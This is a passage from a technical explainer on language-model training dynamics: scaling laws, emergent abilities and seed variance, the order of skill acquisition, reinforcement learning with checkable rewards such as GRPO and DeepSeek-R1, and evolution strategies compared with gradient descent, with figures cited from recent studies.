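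None of these formulas has a term for any ability, and models with almost the same loss can differ on a particular test. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with 1.4 billion parameters, one of which was trained with an additional loss computed on text with random tokens hidden. That model's ordinary loss on new text was 3.32, against 3.35 for the other. It scored 55% on a test of yes-or-no reading questions, where the other scored 45% and guessing would score 50%. On six other tests the two models were within 2.2 points of each other, and on two of those the model with the additional loss scored slightly lower. Some of these differences may be chance, because models this small score close to guessing on several of the tests.

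### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation of how loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. They assume that what a model learns from text comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or a method of adding numbers, and that a model either has a piece or lacks it. They also assume that the model learns the most useful pieces first, and that how often each piece is needed to predict text follows a power law.

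Suppose predicting text requires the $k$-th skill with a frequency proportional to $1/k^2$. The first skill accounts for 61% of all cases and the second for 15%. Suppose also that the model's loss is one unit higher whenever it lacks the skill it needs.

| Skills learned | Extra loss left | How often text calls for the next skill | Share of the extra loss that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|---|
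| 1 | 0.392 | 1 case in 7 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 1 case in 199 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1 case in 16,780 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 1 case in 1.6 million | 0.1% |

After the model has learned $n$ skills, the extra loss is about $0.6/n$. When it learns its 101st skill, it goes from failing every case that calls for that skill to handling all of them, but the extra loss falls by only 1%, which would be too small to see on a chart of the loss.

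In general, if the frequency of the $k$-th skill is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the extra loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the extra loss also falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which is a scaling law. But if a model must see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, learning ten times as many skills in the $1/k^2$ example takes a hundred times as much data.

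Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial data set of 500 small parity tasks with power-law frequencies. Networks learned each task abruptly, mostly learning the common ones first, and the total loss followed a power law. The team then measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia, a family of open language models that differ mainly in size. The loss dropped suddenly at one model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most.

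The team's explanation is that most tokens depend on many skills at once. This is plausible, since predicting a word in a physics article takes grammar, vocabulary and physics. But it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because both sudden and gradual curves now fit it.

The skill model has nevertheless led to better forecasts of the loss. If a model can run short of either parameters or data, extra data should help a large model more than a small one, which has no room for more skills. Hoffmann's formula simply adds the two terms, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every size. The difference matters more as developers run out of fresh text and have to train on the same text repeatedly. Xu's team trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million different tokens, with many passes over each set, and the benefit of extra data did grow with model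 size. They proposed

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens and $\rho$ sets how strongly the scarcer resource dominates. The team fitted each formula to the smaller data sets and predicted the loss at 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 for this formula and 0.031 for Hoffmann's. These runs are tiny by the standards of commercial models, so the formula's accuracy at large scale is unknown.

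A good fit still does not show that skills are separate or arrive suddenly, because other kinds of learning also produce power laws. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a toy network to reproduce 1,024 features of different frequencies. When each feature had its own dimension, the network learned common features long before rare ones, and how fast the loss fell depended on the data. With at most half as many dimensions as features, the features had to overlap inside the network, which is called superposition. The network then learned them all in parallel, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, whatever the feature frequencies. Large language models also have far more features than dimensions, so parallel learning may partly explain why their loss falls smoothly.

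### The dispute over emergence

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. One of their examples was arithmetic in GPT-3, where accuracy stayed close to zero in versions with up to several billion parameters and then rose steeply in larger ones.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right independently with the same probability, its score is that probability raised to the tenth power.

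| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test counts an answer only when every digit is right, a model can get much better at predicting single digits while its score stays near zero, and the score then rises sharply. Many published jumps became smooth curves under a measure that gives partial credit, such as the probability of the correct answer. But in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, about 8% of the sharpest jumps remained.

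An all-or-nothing score can jump even when a model improves gradually, so such a jump is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. To find out whether sudden changes also occur, researchers need continuous measures and more than one training run at each model size.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most scaling studies train one model per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds at each size, differing only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

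As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high at one size. Researchers who do only one run per size will usually get something close to the most common score, so they can report a sudden breakthrough when the odds of success have changed only slightly.

Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly, from 13.5% to 81.5%. A researcher who trains one model per size might see 5%, 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%. Another might see 5%, 90%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability had vanished at the third size.

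One change was abrupt even in the full set of runs. Models with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer, never learned to add the longer numbers. At three layers or two heads, some runs added them very well. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task, though most runs succeed only at much larger sizes.

For the addition task, the runs also formed two groups when the team measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This measure is continuous, so a scoring threshold can't have caused the split. Schaeffer and his co-authors' argument therefore doesn't account for every jump.

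Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of finished models from Alibaba, and gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights. They continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the data was questions, runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. Some scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the model with 1.5 billion parameters reached about that level or better. The loss on the questions also fell into separate clusters, whereas the overall training loss varied smoothly from run to run.

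This is good evidence that chance matters in larger models too, but the lucky runs mostly gained the ability to use a format. The other layers kept what they learned in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much the abilities of two models trained from scratch would differ.

### What a model is waiting for

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed abilities through ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size there are ten runs with different seeds, and each run has 154 saved copies, or checkpoints, from its 143,000 steps. The team tested four simple abilities:

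- copying a string that appeared earlier, such as a list of digits
- completing a word that had already occurred, so that "atten" leads to "tion"
- continuing a numbered list
- naming the right person in a sentence like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to ..."

The team counted a model as having an ability once the correct token became its most probable prediction. Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, but at widely different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In the runs the team plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. That probability is a continuous measure, so the jump does not come from a scoring threshold.

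To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoint at which an ability appeared with the one before it:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the test text and recorded every head's attention shares, known together as its attention pattern.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text but forced one head to use its later pattern, leaving everything else as it was, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.
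3. After doing this for every head, they picked the 16 with the largest effect and replaced all 16 patterns at once.

The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the missing probability. In the copying task, two of the important heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to showing the two patterns that make up an induction head. Replacing one head was not enough, because the ability needed several patterns together. So the rest of the network could already do its part, and the ability was limited by the attention patterns.

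Late in training, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment shows only that the rest of the network was ready at most 1,000 steps early. The main analysis also used a single test text per ability. When the team tried several texts for copying, the ability appeared at different times for different texts, and pairs of texts shared on average 23% of their important heads, compared with 5% by chance. Copying in general may therefore develop more gradually than copying one particular string.

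Experiments on artificial tasks support the explanation. In one, a small transformer had to learn 16 parities at once, one for each output. With three relevant positions per output, the loss fell abruptly each time the network learned which positions to attend to for another output. With eight, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right positions, the network learned the task in under 1,000. Patterns were also harder to learn in longer texts, which have more positions to search.

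More attention heads sped up learning in these tasks, even when the total width of the network stayed the same, until individual heads became too small for the task. The team suspects that each head has an independent chance of finding the pattern. If each had a 10% chance of finding it in time, at least one of 8 heads would succeed 57% of the time, and at least one of 32 heads 97% of the time. This would explain why the timing depends on chance and why larger models tend to learn the pattern sooner, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

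### Random times, stable order

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that different models learn skills in a similar order, even though much of training is left to chance. They tested ten models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points each in the first trillion tokens of pretraining. Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 were composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

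For each model, the team ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed 80%. They compared every pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The 45 pairs averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early in every model, followed by simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally harder and composite tasks. The order was similar even for two models trained on quite different data, one of them largely on code.

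In 54 of 76 cases, a composite appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. A composite that appeared before a part may still have depended on it, because each task has its own prompts and format, and a model may fail a simple task for reasons that don't affect the composite.

The agreement depends on how one defines when a model has acquired a skill. When Liu and colleagues defined it as the point when a model reached a fixed share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very poor best score almost at once. The 0.81 may also be somewhat too high. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, and some, such as spelling words backwards, stayed near zero in most models, so the models' rankings of those tasks match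 automatically.

The timing of skills can vary randomly between runs while their order stays the same, if the skills' typical times are far enough apart. Suppose that models typically learn three skills after 2, 20 and 200 billion tokens, and that luck can halve or double any of these times. The skills would then appear after 1 to 4, 10 to 40 and 100 to 400 billion tokens, always in the same order. Two skills with typical times of 20 and 25 billion tokens would often swap places. If typical times and luck combine in this simple way, a correlation of 0.81 means that luck and all the other differences between models account for roughly a fifth of the variation in timing. Nobody has measured both effects in the same models. Liu's team had one run per model, while Baherwani's had ten but tested only four abilities.

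The order itself probably comes from the data and from how skills build on each other. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derived an approximate rule that the time needed to learn a skill is

$$T \propto \frac{\kappa}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of examples that need the skill and $\kappa$ is how hard it is to learn given the skills the model already has. A composite is easier once its parts are in place, so it will normally come later, unless the data contain so many examples of it that learning it directly is faster.

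Minniti and colleagues produced both outcomes with the same set of logical tasks, in which "child" tasks built on the results of "parent" tasks. When child tasks were about as common in the data as parent tasks, the network learned the parents first. When child tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them first. The order therefore depends on how common each task is in the data. Language models may learn skills in a similar order largely because their training text contains similar skills in similar proportions. The rule has not been tested on natural text, where no one can list the skills or count how often each is needed.

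### What can be forecast before training

A developer can forecast a model's final loss well by extending a curve from smaller models that use the same data and settings. The forecast can still be wrong for the largest model in a series. Michaud and colleagues examined seven Pythia models, and the largest departed from the curve that the other six followed.

The developer can also expect simple skills to appear in much the same order as in earlier models. Small models can show the odds of learning a skill and how those odds change with size, but only if the developer trains enough of them. Even if ten out of ten runs fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%. Zhao and colleagues recommend extending two curves to larger sizes, one for the chance of success and one for the score of a successful run. But if a skill is beyond the capacity of every small model, neither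 curve has a starting point.

No one can predict exactly when a skill will appear in a given run, because the timing depends on the starting weights. If the odds of a skill appearing are near even, no one can reliably predict whether a single large run will have it, and developers rarely train a frontier model twice. Forecasting from the skills themselves would require knowing how frequent and how difficult they are. Liu's team used a model's internal values to predict how its accuracy on a composite task had developed, but they took those values from prompts that the model already answered correctly, so the method works only in hindsight.

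Most of this evidence comes from tasks such as copying a string or changing a word to capitals, in models with at most 13 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that an ability such as writing a long proof, part of which models learn after pretraining, appears in the same way.

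## Training on rewards

Pretraining works because existing text supplies the correct next token at every step. No such text exists for a proof that no one has written, but an attempt is often easy to check. A computer can run a program against tests or compare the final number of a calculation with the known result. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several outputs, a program or another model scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

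### The policy gradient

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model responds to a prompt with the output $y$, and let $r(y)$ be that output's score, or reward. RL tries to raise the average reward:

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

The sum covers every possible output, which is far too many to list. But only $\pi(y)$ depends on the parameters, and the slope of $\pi(y)$ equals $\pi(y)$ times the slope of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

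$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y)$$

This is an average over the outputs the model produces, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. Backpropagation computes $\nabla \ln \pi(y)$ just as it does in pretraining. An output with a reward of 1 causes the same update as if it were a training text, and an output with a reward of 0 causes none. The update doesn't use the slope of the reward, so a checker that returns only "right" or "wrong" works.

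In practice, training subtracts a baseline $b$ from each reward:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's outputs. The probabilities of all outputs must add up to one, so the average of $\nabla \ln \pi(y)$ is zero. Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, but it reduces the noise. If a bad answer scores 100 and a good one 101, then without a baseline, whichever answer is sampled gets a strong push upwards. With a baseline of 100.5, the good answer gets a push of 0.5 and the bad one a push of −0.5.

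In GRPO, a widely used method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the baseline is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones count 0.75 each and the wrong ones −0.25 each. The usual version also divides these numbers by the spread of the group's rewards.

The logarithm of an output's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the update gives every token in a successful attempt the same weight, including those in a pointless detour. Useful steps become more likely relative to detours only over many attempts, because they occur more often in the successful ones. Training also reinforces anything else that successful attempts have in common, whether or not the developers wanted it.

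### Why rare successes teach so little

Suppose the model answers a question with a single token, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. The network computes a number called a logit for each possible answer, and its last step turns the logits into probabilities. If the right answer has probability $p$, the average reward is also $p$, and its slope with respect to the right answer's logit is $p(1-p)$. When the training data contain the right answer, as in pretraining, the gradient for that logit has size $1-p$.

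The table compares the two, with a learning rate of 0.1 and only the right answer's logit changing.

| Starting probability | Push from rewards | Steps to reach 50% | Push from copying the answer | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 65 | 0.8 | 21 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1,080 | 0.99 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 10,100 | 0.999 | 79 |

When the model is most wrong, the slope is steepest for copying and almost zero for rewards. Real training also has to estimate these average slopes from samples. If the probability of a right answer is 0.1%, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time. In all the other groups, the rewards and the baseline are 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the update, and a model that never samples the right answer cannot learn it from rewards.

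Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this on the task of writing one particular film quotation word for word. They changed the starting probability by fine-tuning some copies of each model to be more likely to produce the quotation and others to almost never produce it, then ran RL with a reward for only the exact quotation.

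| Model | Version | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Boosted | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | Unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | Boosted | 28.75% | 99.6% |

RL therefore depends heavily on what pretraining has already made possible. But Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) showed in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* that how rare a behavior can be and still be reinforced depends on how long training lasts. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times out of five, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool works. After two failures with the key, the other tool is more likely to work. They varied how often players in the training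 games switched at that point, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000.

With the standard budget of about 100,000 attempts, no run learned to switch if the games had shown it once in 232 decisions or less often. RL made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding use of the key, which usually works. Most runs learned to switch for either all nine kinds of obstacle tested (53 of 210 runs) or none of them (138 runs).

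The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won, calculated from the model before RL. A run had even odds of success with about 35 such groups, a one in ten chance with 10, and a nine in ten chance with 80. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at a rate of once in 232, which had been too rare for runs to learn from before. The threshold of 35 is specific to this small world, but the experiment gives a concrete meaning to "the model can't learn this from rewards", which is that it had too few successes to learn from.

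Partial credit can also help. Clay's team took a competition problem that a 7-billion-parameter model solved 4% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10%, and rewarding five intermediate steps as well raised it to 92%. But this was a single problem, and the team knew the solution and chose which steps to reward. Fine-tuning had stopped one version of the model from giving the right answer. With partial credit, that version learned to earn some of the credit but still never gave the right answer.

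### Reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, made RL on checkable answers the standard way to train models that reason at length. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its rewards came from simple rules about whether the answer was right and in the required format, with no human ratings. In the purest version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model. Accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%, and the model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The full R1 recipe added several stages:

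1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on a small set of long worked solutions, so that its reasoning is readable.
2. Run RL on mathematics, programming and logic problems with checkable answers.
3. Collect the best outputs and fine-tune on them, together with examples of other tasks.
4. Run RL again, now with an added reward for helpful and harmless answers.

The longer solutions matter because writing down intermediate results lets the model compute in more sequential steps, much as the running products made parity learnable. But in RL, people don't have to supply those intermediate results. The model produces many attempts, and the ones that work tend to contain useful steps.

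*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from September 2026, describes a very similar sequence of supervised fine-tuning, then RL, then on-policy distillation, in which the model writes outputs and a stronger model's probabilities show how each token should change. DeepSeek used existing training algorithms for this stage and focused on automatically generating tasks with reference solutions and reward signals, filtering them and adjusting their difficulty. It also built environments where the model can act and a program can score the result. DeepSeek credits essentially all of the gains to larger, more varied and more checkable tasks. This fits the arithmetic above, since a model learns from a task only when some attempts succeed and others fail.

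### Drawing out abilities or creating them

The model may have gained a new ability in the jump from 16% to 70%, or it may already have had the ability and rarely used it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these cases in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of its attempts and another in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

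Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote.

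Lucky guesses might have raised the base models' scores, so the team read their solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved, at least one solution was sound. Unlike RL, training on a stronger model's solutions raised scores however many attempts the model was allowed per problem.

Experiments with meaningless rewards also suggest that RL can draw out tendencies a model already has. Clay's team trained a mathematics model from the Qwen family with random scores on 100 mathematics prompts, and it did better on mathematics tests. Random scores contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the model's existing tendencies. After similar training, a model from the OLMo 3 family fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K.

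Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internals of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during RL on mathematics. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that splits a model's internal values into separate features, on 13 checkpoints together so they could follow the same features throughout the run. About ten features changed substantially. The ones that strengthened mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas, and to arithmetic symbols.

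The share of answers that were both right and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were right in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the gain on the stricter measure therefore came from putting answers in a format the grading program could read. Adding the strengthened features to the base model's internal values, without any RL, raised its score on that measure to 19.2%.

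Longer training raised accuracy more. After 2,000 further steps, the model answered 40.8% of problems correctly, counting answers in any format, compared with 30.0% for the base model. On GSM8K, a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached with RL. On a harder test, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. RL's larger gain on the harder test does not prove that the ability was new. For another model, 29 problems seemed solvable only after RL, but its base version solved every one within 64 attempts.

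RL's changes to the parameters are also unusually simple. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base model's weights from those of the RL-trained model. They split each table of differences into patterns, as Muon does with gradients, kept only the strongest pattern and scaled it up to the size of the whole change. Across 13 models and 10 training algorithms, the simplified models reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The summary of the work describes this as over 99% of the gains, but the figure is a share of final accuracy, and a share of the gain is a stricter measure. If RL raises accuracy from 30% to 50%, a model that scores 49.6% has 99.2% of the final accuracy but 98% of the gain.

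The result did not hold for supervised fine-tuning or distillation, where the weights changed 10 to 100 times as much. A small, simple change does not prove that RL only strengthens abilities the model already has. A large model has hundreds of weight tables, so changing even a single pattern in each one adjusts a great many numbers. A training run that keeps pushing the weights in a consistent direction might also leave one dominant pattern, whether the ability is old or new.

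### What would settle it

Part of the disagreement is about words. A language model gives almost every possible output some tiny probability, so in a strict sense every solution is already present in the base model. If a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. RL has only made likely steps more likely, but the model can now regularly complete a proof that it almost never completed before.

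The two views do make different predictions about problems that the base model can't solve in any affordable number of attempts. If RL only draws out abilities, these problems should stay unsolved. A fair test would have to:

- give the base model a good prompt and many thousands of attempts, so that a bad format doesn't count as a missing ability
- train on rewards alone, without solutions from a stronger model
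- test on new problems, so that the model can't succeed by remembering answers
- look for new features or circuits, in addition to stronger versions of old ones

No study so far meets all of these conditions, though *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) comes close on some of them. It trained a model with 1 billion parameters and started RL from checkpoints along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the model's one-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, though only with some random seeds. RL applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint raised both the one-attempt score and the score with 32 attempts. When the model was first fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same questions, RL raised the one-attempt score but slightly lowered the 32-attempt score. So part of the narrowing that Yue's team saw may depend on earlier training, although their main mathematics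 experiments also started from models without such fine-tuning. The comparison also stops at 32 attempts, and some of Yue's base models took the lead only with more attempts than that.

The clearest evidence that rewards can create abilities is AlphaZero, which is not a language model. As a commenter on the forum post *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* points out, it started from random play and reached superhuman strength at board games. Self-play makes learning unusually easy, because nearly every game of Go has a winner, however bad the players are. A random network that writes proofs would almost never produce a correct one, so it would get almost no reward to learn from.

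### Starting from a better model each time

RL can take a model beyond what it could originally do, because each round of training changes which outputs the model samples in the next. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem in 1% of its attempts, and a harder kind requires the same solution plus a further step that the model gets right 1% of the time. It then solves the harder kind once in 10,000 attempts, and a group of eight attempts contains a success 0.08% of the time. If RL raises the success rate on the first kind to 90%, the rate on the harder kind becomes 0.9%, and about 7% of groups contain a success. Each round strengthens only outputs that the model can already produce, but, as with the staircase functions, learning one step makes the next learnable, so after several rounds the model can solve problems that were far out of its original reach.

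The game experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera's team support this. With one start from the base model, 9 of 10 seeds learned the switch, but only 3 of 10 did when they split the same budget between eight fresh starts. Early successes made later ones more likely, and each restart lost that progress. In one run, the model never tried the second tool on one of the nine obstacles during RL, yet its tendency to switch there rose by 93 percentage points because training on the other obstacles had taught it a general habit of switching.

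Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. Before each round, they measured which problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. They then gave it a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve and ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty. The share of test problems solved in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. It is unclear how much of the gain came from RL, because Yue's team had already found that learning from a stronger model extends what a model can solve.

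Repetition helps only if the model keeps producing varied attempts and the developer keeps supplying tasks that it sometimes solves. The fall in pass@256 that Yue's team measured suggests that training can reduce variety, and a model that settles on one approach produces nothing else to reward. Developers can maintain the supply of suitable tasks by adjusting their difficulty, as DeepSeek does. If both conditions hold, it matters less whether any one round created an ability or drew it out. The distinction still matters for forecasting a single short run, where the base model's success rate is a strong predictor of what RL will achieve. The dispute has so far involved models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than those that produced the mathematical results of 2026.

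## Gradient descent compared with random search and evolution

Reinforcement learning learns from scores alone, but it still uses backpropagation to work out how each parameter should change. A simpler method skips backpropagation, changes the parameters at random and keeps the changes that score well. If this random search does as well as gradient descent, the success of both comes from the network, the data or the starting point. The guess-and-check experiments made this comparison on small image tasks, using networks with no earlier training. Since 2025, researchers have also made it for language models with billions of parameters.

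### What a random step achieves

Suppose a random change adds an independent number of typical size 1 to each of $d$ parameters. The change has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, by the Pythagorean theorem, but its component along any one fixed direction, such as the gradient, is only about 1. When $d$ is large, almost all of the change is therefore perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 for 100 parameters and 0.00003 for a billion.

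How much this matters depends on what sideways movement does to the loss. If the loss is half the squared distance from the bottom of a bowl that curves equally in all $d$ directions, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the bottom in one step. A step in a random direction, even one of the best possible length, removes on average $1/d$ of the remaining loss. With a billion parameters, it would take about a billion such steps to bring the loss down to 37% of its starting value. But if only 1,000 of the directions curve and the rest are flat, movement along the flat ones doesn't change the loss, and about 1,000 steps give the same reduction.

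### Evolution strategies

The earliest evolution strategy, from the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg in the 1960s, compared one parent with one randomly changed offspring and kept the better one. Modern versions use all the offspring, including the bad ones. From the current parameters $\theta$, the computer makes $N$ copies, adds random noise $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to each, and measures each copy's reward $R_i$. It then moves the parent by a weighted average of the noise:

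$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean reward}}{\text{spread of the rewards}}$$

The earlier two-weight network, with weights of 0.5 and 1 and loss slopes of −4 and −2, illustrates this estimate. Four offspring are made by changing each weight by 0.1 in either direction, and the reward is minus the loss.

| First weight | Second weight | Loss | Weight in the average ($Z$) |
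|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.84 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.60 | −1.29 |

The average raises the first weight by $0.90\alpha$ and the second by $0.44\alpha$. This is almost the same two-to-one ratio as the slopes, so the method has approximately found the gradient's direction using only forward passes.

The gradient estimate gets worse as parameters are added. If the loss is linear and noise-free, the estimate from $N$ trials with $d$ parameters has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{N/(N+d)}$ with the true gradient. With a billion parameters, even a cosine of 0.1 would take about ten million trials per step. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with about as much computation as three forward passes. Researchers therefore long assumed that evolution strategies could not work on large models. Earlier projects had used 10,000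 or more offspring per step for networks of at most a few million parameters.

### Thirty trials for billions of parameters

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 offspring per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and the older PPO, on all seven models, given the same number of attempts at training problems. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) ran a similar comparison with equal training compute. The table gives accuracy in percent.

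| Model | Year | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 2025 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 2026 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2025 | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2026 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 |

The results for evolution strategies agree closely, but those for reinforcement learning differ widely. Qiu's team took reinforcement learning's failure on the smallest model as a sign that it needs a better starting point, but reinforcement learning did not fail on that model in the later study. There is good evidence that evolution strategies work and need little tuning, but weaker evidence on how far they beat well-tuned reinforcement learning. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown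 reached 75.1% after 100 steps of evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO.

The method also suits goals that are hard to express as a reward for a single output. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used it to train on the relationship between a model's answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knows the answer.

### How bad offspring improve the parent

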